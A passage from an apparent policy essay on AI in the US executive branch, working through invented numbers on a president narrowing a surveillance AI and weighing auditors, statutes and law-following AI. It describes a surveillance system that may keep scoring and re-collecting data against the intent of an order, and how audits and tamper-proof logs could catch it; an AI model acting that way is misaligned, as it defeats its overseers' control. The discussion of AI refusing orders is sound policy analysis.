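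Congress could gain even more, since it has fewer resources for oversight. An intelligence committee has a few dozen staff to oversee agencies with many thousands of employees. With a cleared AI assistant, its members could check years of agency reports for inconsistencies, which they now lack the staff and time to do.

Such an adviser would still get most of its facts from the agencies. If a president asked whether an unnamed source was reliable, the adviser could give the file a more careful reading, but it could not read a file that the CIA had left out. Two AI systems could also make the same mistakes, especially if one company had made both. The adviser would need separate training, separate data where possible, and operators who did not work for the agency it was checking.

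The president herself might undermine the AI. DiNapoli (2026), replying to Rozenshtein, notes that a model centred on the Oval Office could change how presidents make decisions and keep records. A model trained to predict what the president wants is useful for passing her wishes down to officials, but it is a poor source of unwelcome facts. A president who disliked an AI's assessment could have the AI retrained, and newspapers would have no dismissal like General Kruse's to report.

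### A president who wants less surveillance

An example with invented numbers helps show where a president might lose control. Suppose a guardian AI protects a country of 300 million people, 1,000 of whom are planning a catastrophic attack. It scores everybody and closely watches anyone who scores above a threshold. A new president has promised to raise the threshold so that the system watches far fewer innocent people.

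| | Old setting | President's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of innocent people watched | 1 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| Innocent people watched | About 3 million | About 90,000 |
| Plotters watched | 990 | 800 |
| Plotters missed | 10 | 200 |

Plotters are so rare that, at the old setting, the system watches about 3,000 innocent people for every plotter, even though it is wrong about only one innocent person in a hundred. The president's setting would free about 2.9 million people from surveillance but would miss another 190 plotters.

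She gives the order in her first week. The agency does not refuse, but it sends her a briefing about the 190 plotters. Nobody has a list of the 1,000, so the figure of 190 is an estimate by the system and the people who run it. If the true figure were 19, she would probably go ahead, and if it were 900, she would probably stop. She can't tell whether the estimate is right unless someone outside the agency can test it. She might well drop the order, and everyone involved could honestly say the decision was hers.

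If the president insists, operators can change the setting in minutes, whereas a human agency would have to retrain thousands of analysts and persuade them to comply. AI helps her most at this stage, because far fewer people could slow her down.

It is harder for the president to control how her order is interpreted. The system still has to read everybody's messages to decide who scores above the new line, and the agency's lawyers could reasonably conclude that "watching" means close monitoring and does not include scoring. Because the system's objective is still to find plotters, it might also follow the contacts of the remaining 90,000 people more intensively and collect much of the same material again. The president wanted the government to know less about ordinary people, but she may have only shortened the list of people it monitors closely.

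Finally, she has to find out whether it happened. The agency reports that the list has fallen to 90,800 people. An independent auditor picks 300 people at random from the 2.9 million who should have come off it, and checks whether the system still watches them. If it secretly still watches 1 per cent of them, the audit has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If it still watches only 0.1 per cent, or 2,900 people, the chance of detection falls to about a quarter.

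The calculation works only if the auditor has a complete record of what the system did. Sampling cannot reveal a search that nobody logged, and unlogged searches are already a problem under Section 702. The log would have to come from equipment that the operators could not alter. The president would also have to define surveillance clearly enough for the auditor to recognise it.

Her difficulty resembles Trump's in Syria, because a president usually learns the size of a watch list, like the number of troops, from the people she is trying to control. If an attack followed, her successor would also face great pressure to restore the old setting.

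### Whether the proposed safeguards would help her

Objectives set by statute would help settle what her order means. If a law defined scoring a person's messages as surveillance, the agency's lawyers could not easily say otherwise. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could also require its approval before the executive branch deploys highly capable AI, though he admits that a president could veto such a law or interpret it narrowly. A statute would also stay in force after later elections, so a president who wanted less surveillance than the law required would need Congress to agree.

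Some proposals would require several branches of government to approve any change to the system. This would protect the country from a president who wanted to turn the system against his opponents, and from an operator who wanted to change it secretly. But it would also let Congress or the courts block the president in the example from reducing surveillance, much as Congress stopped Obama from closing Guantánamo. A rule could instead let a president narrow the system without other branches' approval and require wider approval only to expand it. A corrupt president could then narrow it to protect his own violent supporters, so the rule would have to limit this power to general settings and prohibit exemptions for named people or groups.

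Outside auditors are the most useful safeguard in her case, because most of her problems come from relying on the operators' numbers. Rozenshtein suggests an inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems, but notes that agencies can capture their inspectors. Glennon would expect that, and Trump's dismissals showed that a president can also remove them. An auditor who answered to Congress as well as the president, and who had a copy of the system and its logs, would be harder to fool or silence. The audits would still be secret, so voters would have to trust the auditor instead of the agency.

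The last proposal is to build AI that obeys the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when the person in charge orders them. Such refusals would make up for some of the resistance lost when software replaces officials. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) applies the argument to the federal workforce, where it predicts AI will arrive under this administration or a later one.

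A law-following guardian would protect people best from orders that are clearly criminal, such as an order to help kill a rival. It would do less for the president in the example, because the broad surveillance she inherited may be legal. It would also need somebody to tell it what the law means. If a government lawyer writing in secret had done that, the system would have collected everybody's phone records, as the NSA did. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that nobody is yet sure how to build such a system or whether Congress would insist on it.

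In the Anthropic case, the appeals court held that a supplier can be a security risk because it trains a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorised, whatever the supplier's motive. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so it might in principle accept a system that refused unlawful ones. But the supplier and the Pentagon could disagree about what is lawful, and the ruling gives a supplier that expects to lose its contracts over such a disagreement more reason to let the Pentagon decide.
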